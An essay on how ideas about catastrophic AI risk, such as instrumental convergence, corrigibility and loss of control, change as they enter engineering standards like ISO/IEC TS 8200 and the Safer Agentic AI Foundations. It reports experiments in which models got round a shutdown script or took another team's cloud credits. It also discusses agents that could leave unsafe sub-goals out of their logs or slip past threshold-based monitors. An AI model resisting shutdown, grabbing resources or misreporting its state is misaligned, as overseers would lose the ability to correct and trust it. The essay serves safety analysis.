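# How AI risk ideas change as they spread into engineering professions and standards bodies

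## The original ideas, and how engineers define risk and write standards

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems cause harm on a scale from mass casualties to human extinction, or permanently take decisions about the future out of human hands. Much of its vocabulary came from a small group of philosophers and computer scientists who wrote in the 2000s and early 2010s about machines that did not yet exist. Engineering societies, standards committees and government measurement agencies came to the subject later. Their members had decades of practice in making lifts, aircraft and medical devices acceptably safe, and they had their own vocabulary for that work. The older ideas changed as these groups fitted them into documents with numbered clauses and agreed definitions. How much any change matters depends on what the original work claimed, and those claims were more qualified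 than their reputation suggests.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument starts with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot in a talk, whose transcript he published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*.

An intelligent system, in this argument, is anything that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal or the software. Once powerful enough, such a system can rewrite its own code, and it has reason to improve itself because an improvement benefits it for the rest of its future. A careless rewrite might alter its goal and lead its future self to work for something else, so it also has reason to get the goal clear and protect it. It has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences too. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York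 to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel. Economists have a theorem that an agent free of such exploitable inconsistencies behaves as if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some numerical score over outcomes. A chess robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own measure being switched off is a terrible outcome, and it will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so an intelligent system will try to acquire them, with no built-in concern for who loses out.

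Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and attached two conditions. They appear in "sufficiently advanced" systems, and they are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact ("goal-content integrity"), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Even an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, since it could always use more to check again that it had made 32. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence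 can go with more or less any final goal, which implies that high intelligence alone would not make a machine kind.

Bostrom limited the thesis to agents that are sufficiently intelligent and have goals reaching some way into the future. He listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals, and others in which more knowledge or resources would not be worth acquiring. He disliked the word "drive" because filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He also denied that the thesis makes behaviour easy to predict, since an agent might pursue those values by means nobody has thought of. The original claim is therefore a conditional one about capable, goal-directed agents, and it does not depend on malice or consciousness. Later statements often include the words "by default", which leave open that good design could remove the tendency.

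Part of the thesis now has a mathematical proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in certain environments most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open, and a machine that is off has no options. A toy case gives the flavour. An agent can enter an "off" state and stay there, or walk into a room and settle in state A or state B. Hand out three different rewards among the three states at random. The best one lands on "off" a third of the time, so two thirds of the assignments favour staying on; with ninety-nine states in the room, it is 99 per cent. The general measure of a state's power is

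(1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the weight on future rewards, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that an agent picks up in training, a line of work that *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews along with a caution about reasoning from optimal agents to trained ones.

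Philosophers have criticised this gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He notes that money would help with most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank because he has other values too. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He also objects to the counting argument. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering the network and never leaving. Either there is an easy fix, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the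 instrumental convergence thesis, but proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power unless one knows something about its goals. The prediction is sharper for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, which is the case Bostrom had most in mind.

Tests on actual models have had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, the resistance disappeared, which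 suggests that much of it came from muddled instructions.

With that problem in mind, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a model had to prevent a cloud-budget shortfall and could do so by taking another team's credits. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the approved route raised the count from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, but telling the model that the stakes were critical made no difference. Among runs where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less when it no longer helped with the task. This last result is closest to the theory because it ties the behaviour to usefulness. But the paper cautions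 that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis, and taking 500 credits from another department is far less serious than taking over. The thesis is fairly sound as a claim about what would be useful to an agent, but much less secure as a forecast of what any particular system will do.

### Corrigibility and loss of control

If capable agents tend to resist correction, the obvious project is to build one that doesn't. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named this property in this literature and set four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

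The difficulty appears even in a simple model, where an agent pursues its ordinary goal until somebody presses the shutdown button, and then gets a fixed score for shutting down. If the score is too low, the agent will accept some loss on its ordinary goal to stop people pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers on purpose. Designers can balance these incentives in simple cases, but Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposed its own method but still described progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible as slight.

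They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist. They thought it unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and compared this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. Controllability, the nearest engineering term, is a different property. It means that an outside agent can observe a system's state, intervene in its operation and take over. A system could be controllable in that sense for years and still be incorrigible, if it never had the means to resist.

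Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Engineers took up the term without a settled definition. It already appears in law and policy, but people who use it disagree on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention whether they regain it. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows, uses the phrase only for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A runaway agent that an operator stops after an hour might meet the first definition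 but would not meet the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, actionable definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines "control" at all.

### A list of catastrophes

Instrumental convergence concerns one route to disaster. Catastrophe typologies try to cover all of them, and an influential one comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sorted the dangers into four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

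| Source of risk | What happens | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do harm on purpose, for example to create a deadly pathogen | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition pushes companies or militaries to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them | Environmental or structural |
| Organisational risks | Human factors and complex systems raise the chance of a catastrophic accident | Accidental |
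| Rogue AIs | Agents escape control, through mechanisms such as specification gaming or goals that drift | Internal |

Others had described many of these risks separately, but the paper's abstract argues for a systematic treatment to "better inform efforts to mitigate them". Each source of risk calls for a different remedy. Limiting access to the most dangerous systems, for example, helps against terrorists but does little about a race between governments. The list is therefore a way to divide up the work, and it doesn't assign probabilities to the risks. Instrumental convergence falls under the fourth row. The third row clearly draws on safety engineering, so ideas were also moving from engineering into AI risk research.

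Engineers also had plenty of AI safety work of their own. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or corrupted images, and the smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", the category that includes corrigibility. The search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, so the review undercounts that work. Still, it gives a fair idea of what an engineer in the field was likely to have read.

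### What engineers mean by risk

Two definitions matter most, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 31000, its general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. A company that follows ISO 31000 can list a missed market opportunity and a fatal accident in the same risk register.

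ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC Guide 51 for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. On a table saw, the spinning blade is the hazard, a hand near the blade is a hazardous situation, and a severed finger is the harm. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. Engineers often plot probability against severity on a grid called a risk matrix.

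Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce risk: design the hazard out, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings. Soares and colleagues make much the same point with their toaster example, since removing an agent's incentive to resist designs the hazard out, while restraining an agent that wants to resist adds a guard.

Other parts of the AI risk argument fit these definitions badly. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect the same hazard in many different systems, so it is not a harm and not quite a hazard either. On a literal reading of Guide 51, a future in which machines make all the decisions contains no harm if people are healthy and their property is intact.

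### How a standard comes about

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42 first met in April 2018 and has more than 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its voting members are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and DIN for Germany, which send experts to its working groups.

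A document begins as a proposal for new work, which the national bodies vote on. A working group then writes drafts, and the subcommittee circulates a committee draft for comment. Commenters fill in a form with the clause, the type of comment, their objection and the wording they want instead, and the working group has to answer them. A draft international standard then goes to a wider vote, and passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If technical changes follow, a final draft usually goes to another vote before publication.

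ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, took just over four years to produce. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, by which time ChatGPT had come out. The procedure aims at consensus, which for ISO requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, but not unanimity. An idea gets into a standard when someone can propose wording that few others will oppose, which probably favours modest claims over dramatic ones, whatever their merits.

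Some of the resulting documents set requirements, and others give guidance. In a standard that sets requirements, "shall" marks what a user must do to claim conformity. Guidance documents use "should", as in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation, which must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself. An auditor can therefore certify a company against it without establishing that any particular model is safe.

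The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society whose volunteers write technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. It also publishes non-binding discussion papers, such as *Ethically Aligned Design*, which cites Omohundro and Bostrom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that does measurement science and issues guidance but does not regulate. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The press calls all of these documents "standards", so a report that an idea is "in the standards" may mean very little or quite a lot.

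### Four ways an idea can change

An idea that enters such a document can change in at least four ways. The examples here are invented.

Narrowing keeps a term but makes it cover less, as when a committee writing about warehouse robots defines "loss of control" as a dropped radio link between robot and operator. A dropped link is a real case of the original idea, but only a small part of it.

In substitution, the same word is used with a different meaning. A guideline recommends "self-preservation" for delivery drones, where the term refers to landing before the battery runs out. None of Omohundro's argument remains, although a keyword search would count the guideline as a hit.

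Conversion turns a claim or an aim into a requirement that an inspector can check. For example, "The agent should not resist shutdown" becomes "the system shall stop within 500 milliseconds of the operator's command, in each of 100 trials". The new requirement is far more useful on a factory floor, but inspectors who test it learn only whether the system stops, not whether it has any incentive to avoid stopping.

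Omission is the hardest change to see because the published text doesn't show what was left out. For example, a working group might borrow a four-part list of catastrophes, fail to agree on how to assess rogue AI, and publish only the other three parts.

A passage can change in several of these ways at once, and none of them is a mistake in itself. For example, a narrower term may be the right one for warehouse robots.

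Sociologists call the wider process translation, a term Michel Callon used in a 1986 study of scallop fishing in Brittany's St Brieuc Bay. Three researchers wanted to try a Japanese method of cultivating scallops. To do so, they had to restate what fishermen and fellow scientists wanted so that everyone's interests seemed to depend on the research programme. This worked for a while, until some of the fishermen dredged the protected scallops. In Callon's account, translation always involves someone speaking for others, who may turn out to disagree.

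Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer answered him in 1989 with a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Trappers, amateur naturalists, administrators and professional zoologists all contributed to the same collection without ever agreeing on what it was for. They could work together because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but firm enough to remain recognisably the same. One example was the standardised form on which trappers recorded where and when they had caught an animal. The forms gave the zoologists data for a theory of evolution that the trappers didn't need to care about. An entry for "loss of control" in a risk register could work the same way, since a robotics engineer, a regulator and an alignment researcher might all sign it with different events in mind.

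## The case that translation makes the ideas usable

An engineer who builds purchasing software can agree with Bostrom's paper and still not know what to change in the product. Bostrom wrote about intelligent agents in general, whereas the engineer has one agent, a release date and a manager who wants to know who is responsible for the risk. For this reason, people who favour translating the ideas into engineering documents argue that an engineer can act on an idea about AI risk only once it has an owner, a requirement for the owner to meet, and evidence that an auditor can inspect.

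The need for an owner is clearest when several organisations contribute to one system. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical mistake by an AI agent that several parties, including the model's developer, could have prevented. Unless someone has written down whose job it is to deal with such a mistake, each party can reasonably expect another to do so. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that adopt agents, has a section on allocating accountability across a system's life.

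An owner can use a requirement to judge when the job is done, and an auditor checks that judgment because owners have an interest in saying the job is done. Hessami (2024), in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, put this in terms of duty of care. If competent outsiders examine a product, the company can show that it took the care it owed to people the product might hurt.

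Developers of AI agents already use measures of this kind. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports what 35 of them do about risk. Seven had users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions, eight limited its tools or how it could use them, and nine controlled which data and tools it could reach. One had given up on a fully adaptable agent and now ran a "predefined workflow". Developers can use these measures without a theory of instrumental goals, and each measure limits what an agent with bad instrumental goals could do. The counts are rather low, which a defender of translation could take as a reason to give developers a list of such measures.

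### Who wrote the Safer Agentic AI Foundations

The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group's *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (2024) is such a list. The group uses "agentic AI" to mean systems that pursue goals through a series of actions on their own initiative but still work in bounded domains. Nell Watson, a technology ethicist, chairs the group, and Ali Hessami, a systems engineer who specialises in risk and safety, designed its process. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has attempted something comparable for catastrophic risks in an annex.

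The group had 25 experts when it circulated an early draft in May 2024, and a fuller edition, Volume 1, followed. The work took 26 sessions. On their website, Watson and Hessami now credit 17 regular and 17 occasional contributors, including themselves, from AI, ethics, law, social science and safety engineering. In *Preparing for a New Wave of Agentic AI*, they call the group "grassroots" and describe the result as a "crib sheet" for anyone who must govern these systems.

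The document is not an IEEE standard, but Watson's and Hessami's roles at IEEE could make it look like one. Watson is a member of IEEE's AI Standards Committee and chaired the working group for IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022), a set of certification criteria. Hessami was its technical editor. Hessami also chairs the IEEE 7000 standard on ethics in system design and is vice-chair of IEEE's ethics certification programme, according to Kogan Page's *Ali Hessami*, an author page from the pair's publisher. The matching page, Kogan Page's *Nell Watson*, lists Watson as chair of an IEEE "Agentic AI Expert Focus Group", which is nearly the same name as the one on the draft's cover.

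But the group planned to release its guidelines itself, under a Creative Commons licence, and asked readers to send comments to Watson's and Hessami's own addresses. IEEE authorised a separate project in this area, the *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in September 2025 under a different working group and chair.

### How the method works

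The group used Weighted Factors Analysis, which its leaders had already applied to other standards and certifications. The method begins with an agreed aim, in this case safer agentic AI. The panel then identifies what would help achieve that aim (drivers) and what would hinder it (inhibitors). IEEE's reason for mapping both, given in its transparency criteria, is that good intentions often fail because of staffing, management, technical limits or culture. The May 2024 draft has eight drivers and seven inhibitors.

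Members then weight the factors by importance. They ranked goal alignment as the most important driver and the growth of agents' capabilities as the strongest inhibitor. These weights are expert judgements, and the draft has no rule for using them in a final score.

The panel then breaks each factor into smaller ones. Goal alignment has eight drivers and four inhibitors. One of the drivers is "goal adjustability", which the group explains as corrigibility. The members write requirements from these smaller factors. A company must meet every "normative" requirement that applies to its system and provide evidence for it. An "instructive" requirement is a recommendation, and a company that ignores it can still qualify for a certificate. Baseline requirements apply to every system, and further sets apply to systems of medium and high impact.

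Finally, the panel assigns each requirement to one or more duty-holders and lists the evidence they must produce. A duty-holder may be the developer who builds a component, the integrator who assembles the whole system, the operator who runs a service with it, the maintainer or the regulator. An assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and the usual pass mark is 3.

Nearly all of this apparatus, including the five duty-holders, the three levels and the pass mark, comes from the IEEE transparency criteria. The group changed "ethical" to "safety" in the name of the requirements and put new subject matter in the table. Engineers had designed the format to audit how openly a system works, and the group used it for a claim about machines that seek power.

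### What becomes of power-seeking

The original idea appears almost unchanged in the introduction. In May 2024, the Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group wrote that agents that learn to deceive their operators, "pursue power-seeking instrumental goals" or collude with other misaligned agents "all pose existential threats". Volume 1 changed this to "could pose", which is closer to Bostrom's conditional claim. In *Value and Goal Alignment of Agentic AI*, Watson had given the example of an AI told to cure a disease, which might reason that it needs resources and influence and turn to cybercrime to get them. Watson thought dangerous instrumental goals were very hard to prevent, especially because they are so unpredictable.

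In Goal G1, on goal alignment, the idea becomes a demand on duty-holders, the people responsible for the system: "the formation of instrumental goals must remain within human control". The requirement under G1 is to identify such goals, communicate them, flag them for action and halt execution. As evidence that they have met it, duty-holders must specify the threshold and traits by which they recognise an instrumental goal, and show that they have held an exercise to decide how much risk requires human involvement. They need a mechanism that stops the system when a sub-goal crosses the threshold, and a way to bring a person in. They also need an interface that shows, both live and afterwards, how the system broke its goal into sub-goals, and records that an auditor can read.

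Suppose a company has an agent that keeps a warehouse stocked. The agent divides its task into forecasting demand, comparing suppliers and placing orders, then adds a fourth sub-goal of getting administrator rights in the finance system so that nobody can block an order. The company has listed "new access rights" among the traits that count as dangerous, so the agent halts. A manager refuses the request, and the log records both events. Six months later, an auditor can read the list, the log and the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold. The main advantage of this process is that it works without anyone at the company needing an opinion on superintelligence.

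Much of the original thesis survives in the draft. Agents set themselves goals that nobody gave them, and those goals can be unsafe even when the main goal is harmless. The draft requires sub-goals to aim at good outcomes for people "regardless of overarching goals' alignment", which matches Watson's disease example.

The convergence is missing. G1 has nothing like Bostrom's list of five goals that very different agents would share, so each company must decide for itself which traits to look for. Most of the five do have a counterpart somewhere in the draft, but the group placed them under separate headings:

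| Bostrom's convergent goal | Nearest entry in the May 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Graceful shutdown, including a kill switch that works even if the system resists |
| Keeping its final goals | Goal adjustability, and "incorrigible system" as an inhibitor |
| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement, as an inhibitor |
| Better technology | No clear counterpart |
| Resources | Sandboxing, which keeps a system away from hardware and networks it should not have |

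An engineer can act on each of these entries but would not learn from the table that they have a common cause. Unlike the draft, the original thesis gives a reason to check whether an agent caught collecting credentials has also interfered with its off switch.

The group even treats one of the five partly as a benefit. Its drivers of goal alignment include a system that keeps to an established set of goals, resisting change more the further its behaviour drifts, and a system whose goals people can correct. A designer who wants both must build a system that resists drift but not its operators, which is close to the problem that Soares and colleagues could not solve. The draft doesn't solve it either. Its entry for an incorrigible system suggests "a form of negotiation" to find goals that both sides can accept, which would give the system something like a veto over its own correction.

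The ownership column has a weakness too. In the draft, the group marked all four G1 requirements as normative, placed them at the baseline level and assigned them to all five duty-holders, including the regulator. The case for translation depends on settling who is responsible for what, and assigning every requirement to everyone doesn't do that. The IEEE transparency criteria have the same problem. A company could still divide the work sensibly within its own supply chain, but the table would not help it much.

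### The inhibitors

Many of the concerns in the AI risk literature appear among the inhibitors. These include competitive pressure, with arms races between companies and between countries, deception, and an imbalance in capability that lets a smarter model fool a weaker one. "Near future architectures" covers the possibility that new designs will make today's safety methods less effective. Under "frontier uncertainty", the group considers that an AI system might develop feelings, and that even an aligned one might lash out to stop someone torturing it.

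These entries describe fairly candidly what could defeat the drivers. The draft gives them no requirements, owners or evidence, because the group worked out the full table only for goal alignment, as a demonstration. The method does allow inhibitors to have their own requirements, as the IEEE transparency criteria show. The first inhibitor there is "behavioral obfuscation", which includes attempts to deceive or manipulate people. It is harder to see, though, what an auditor would ask of one company about an arms race.

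### Editions and use since 2024

By May 2026 the group's website listed nine drivers, having added responsible governance since the draft, and still seven inhibitors. *Safer Agentic AI* (Watson and Hessami, 2026), a 336-page book published in January, is the fullest current version of the framework. It is written for senior professionals but keeps the older ideas, with chapters that include "Deceptive and Power-Seeking AI" and "Utility Convergence".

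The draft has levels, evidence requirements and a pass mark, but the website offers no certification scheme, only a book, a newsletter and a discussion group. IEEE does certify AI products for ethics, in a four-phase process that starts with an enquiry and ends with a mark the company can display. For this programme it teaches its four principles of transparency, accountability, privacy and the reduction of algorithmic bias, which do not include agentic safety.

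The authors' statements about readiness don't quite agree. In the draft, they said they used a plain five-point scale because of the "insufficient field application of these criteria". *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, a Kogan Page article that draws on the group's work, tells companies "The practices are proven" but cites no trial of them. It also directs readers to IEEE P3394 for foundational guidance. Julian Padget, a participant in that project, describes it as a standard for the interface through which language-model agents communicate, which is useful but mostly a different subject.

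### Evidence of a process and evidence of safety

An auditor who worked through G1 would mostly collect proof that certain mechanisms exist. For example, one item is evidence of a mechanism for measuring how well the system matches humane intent, which a company could provide even if the mechanism measures badly. The warehouse company could produce its threshold, log and minutes and still have an agent that evades all three. A stricter approach, affirmative safety, would require the developer to show that the risk itself is below a set limit.

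A further difficulty is that the agent supplies part of the record. The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group warned that a model may fail to align its values internally "despite reporting to the contrary", and that the system itself does any translating between its internal state and its observer. An agent that wanted administrator rights for bad reasons, and understood the threshold, would have reason to leave that sub-goal out of its log. The requirement is therefore likely to catch clumsy or candid agents more reliably than the deceptive ones described in the group's introduction. Catching those agents is still useful. Some of the models in *Instrumental Choices* took another team's cloud credits, and a spending limit could have stopped them whatever they wrote in a log.

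*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) offers some evidence on the limits of such controls. It used AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, to test a method that sets safety requirements at the design stage. The method includes a gate that steps in when an index crosses a threshold. It helped only models that already had some tendency to refuse. Models that almost never refused had carried out the harmful task before the index reached the threshold. The tasks came from malicious users, and the test detected refusals by searching for keywords, so the results are a rough guide to what would happen with an agent's own instrumental goals. But G1 also relies on a threshold, and would fail in the same way if the warning sign came too late or never came. The paper presents its method as a complement to safety training, not a replacement.

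Watson and Hessami could accept most of this, because they don't promise a safe system. The group wrote in the draft that AI "can be safer and friendlier, but never safe and friendly per se". IEEE had likewise warned that its certification "cannot cover every potential eventuality". According to Hessami, outside scrutiny establishes whether a company took proper care and where it fell short. Proper care is a smaller claim than safety, but an auditor can check it today. Records also let investigators find out what went wrong after an accident, which matters because nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet.

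The reply is even stronger where the guidance includes tests of behaviour. Kogan Page's article tells companies to attack their own boundaries before deployment, look for cases where an agent reaches its goal by bad means, and give it more scope only after it has met performance and alignment targets. An auditor could test G1 similarly by planting a sub-goal that crosses the company's threshold and checking whether the agent stops. The draft would let an auditor require that test, but would also let them accept a written description of the mechanism instead.

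## The case that translation loses what the ideas claimed

Critics of translation argue that the original ideas described a risk that arises without any faulty mechanism. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists shutdown because it is good at pursuing its goal. A conformity requirement usually calls for a check that a function works under stated conditions. An auditor who plants a forbidden sub-goal and sees the agent halt has learned that the halting mechanism works. The system can pass that check and still have the incentive that Omohundro and Bostrom described, so its maker can meet the requirement without anyone examining the original claim.

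A little probability makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a system stops only when someone tells it to. The chance that it stops when it ought to is then

P(stop | need) = P(command | need) × P(stop | command),

where "need" means that the system is doing something its operators would want to stop. An inspector with a stop button and a stopwatch measures the last term. Instrumental convergence bears mostly on the term before it, because an agent that achieves more by running has an interest in whether the command ever comes. If the button works 999 times in 1,000 but people notice the need for it only half the time, the system stops in about half the cases where it should, while the test report gives a figure of 99.9 per cent. Engineers already worry about operators who miss an alarm, but an ordinary alarm has no stake in whether anybody hears it.

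The shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues contains an agent of this kind. It might, for example, expect 100 points if people leave it to work and 60 if someone presses the button and it shuts down. After the press, it can score only by shutting down, so it does so every time and passes any test of the button. But it expects 40 more points if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to prefer that nobody does.

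Whether such an agent has failed depends on what somebody required of it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definition of failure from a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or can't perform within specified limits. If the specification requires only a working stop button, this agent hasn't failed.

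### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is the obvious document on which to test the argument. SC 42 wrote it as a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects still in development. The Gulf states' standards organisation (GSO, 2025) and a Canadian one (CSA, 2026) have since adopted it under the same title.

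The drafters took their definition of control from software and systems engineering. Controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent.

Suppose an AI system runs the heating and watering in a greenhouse. A system state is a stage of its operation, such as heating or idling, which people can identify from internal parameters or from what they see. Identifying the state is called observation, and a change from one state to another is a state transition. The grower intervenes through control points, such as a switch. In a transfer of control, the grower takes over those points from whoever or whatever held them. This changes who can adjust the heating but doesn't adjust it. Control also takes time and energy, and some side effects are irreversible,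 such as water soaking into the soil.

Clause 5.1 gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and it must be able to "accept and execute" the controller's instructions, which then change its state. The greenhouse system meets both conditions if its display is accurate and its switch works.

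Both conditions concern what a system can do, whereas corrigibility also concerns what it has reason to do. The difference shows up in each of the four requirements that Soares and colleagues set:

| A corrigible agent | Nearest clause in TS 8200 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates or assists correction and shutdown | 5.1: the system can accept and execute instructions | Whether it has reason to prefer that no instruction comes |
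| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | 5.1 and 5.2: the system can represent its states, and qualified people can observe them through logs and debugging tools | Whether its account of itself is honest |
| Repairs broken safety measures, or reports them | 5.3.4: after a failed transition, preset operations such as a reset can return the system to its original state | Whether it would report a fault that left it freer to act |
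| Stays correctable as it changes itself or builds new systems | 7.2.2: requirements for systems that go on learning | Whether the same would hold for a new system that it built |

The second row matters most for an auditor. Clause 6.1 lists three ways for a controller to observe a system: requesting parameter values from it, receiving signals it sends, and watching its physical behaviour. The first two depend on the system to supply the information. That is no problem when the system is greenhouse control software, which has no preference about what the grower believes.

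The closest the definitions come to a system that resists intervention is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The possible causes include communication interruptions, resource limits, security and "system defection". The drafters almost certainly meant "defect", though an alignment researcher might read "defection" as an agent changing sides. Nothing in the definitions or in Clause 5, which explains the concept, describes a system with reasons to avoid intervention. The list of causes is explicitly incomplete, and later clauses deal with uncertainty during a transfer of control and with functional and non-functional tests. A tester who was already thinking about resistance could raise it there.

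But the vocabulary makes the question hard to raise. A state is a stage or phase of operation, and an agent can keep the same goal through every phase. An incentive concerns which states the agent would steer towards if it could. In TS 8200, stakeholders set the target states by identifying which ones they find acceptable, and the document has no corresponding term for states the system itself targets.

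In some places the drafters came closer to the original idea. Under Clause 5.2, a system may be in an unsafe state "yet still operate as specified", which describes the competent chess robot fairly well. The example that follows shows the opposite case, a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan but endangers nobody. The drafters also warned that a deep-learning system may always have states that nobody has identified, and they counted uncertain states as unsafe. On a strict reading, an agent whose goals nobody can establish might never qualify as safe. The definition can therefore accommodate the claim, but Clause 5 has no method for finding out what an agent's goals are.

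The drafters were also probably not translating corrigibility. They compared their use of "control" with its use in six other ISO and IEC documents, but not with its use in the AI risk literature. Controllability is an old idea in control engineering, and they presented it only as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The loss therefore happens later, when a company or regulator treats conformity with TS 8200 as an answer to the problem that Soares and colleagues posed. The company or regulator would then be substituting controllability for corrigibility, and the drafters would be only partly to blame.

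### Systems that fail safely

A fail-safe design moves to a harmless condition when something breaks, like train brakes that clamp on when they lose air pressure. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the project request for what became IEEE 7009, justified the work by the harm that systems can do if they keep operating "after an intended or unintended malfunction". It called for clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations", and for tests that would grade a system's ability to fail safely from weak to strong. These aims are sensible for a delivery robot with a damaged sensor, but a competent agent with a bad sub-goal might never trigger such a mechanism, because its operation is neither unsuccessful nor, in the usual sense, compromised.

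The sponsors expected to ballot a draft in December 2018, but IEEE (2024) did not publish the standard until July 2024. The working group's reading gives a rough idea of what it had in mind. Wallace's introduction to the group's literature collection, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, lists about forty search terms. They include stems for failure, error, anomaly, defect and deviation, but none for goals, incentives or shutdown. This is weak evidence, because the list also includes "risk", "safe" and "autonomous", which would match many papers on AI risk. Wallace also warns that the terms did not limit the group's searches and that a listed source may not have influenced the standard.

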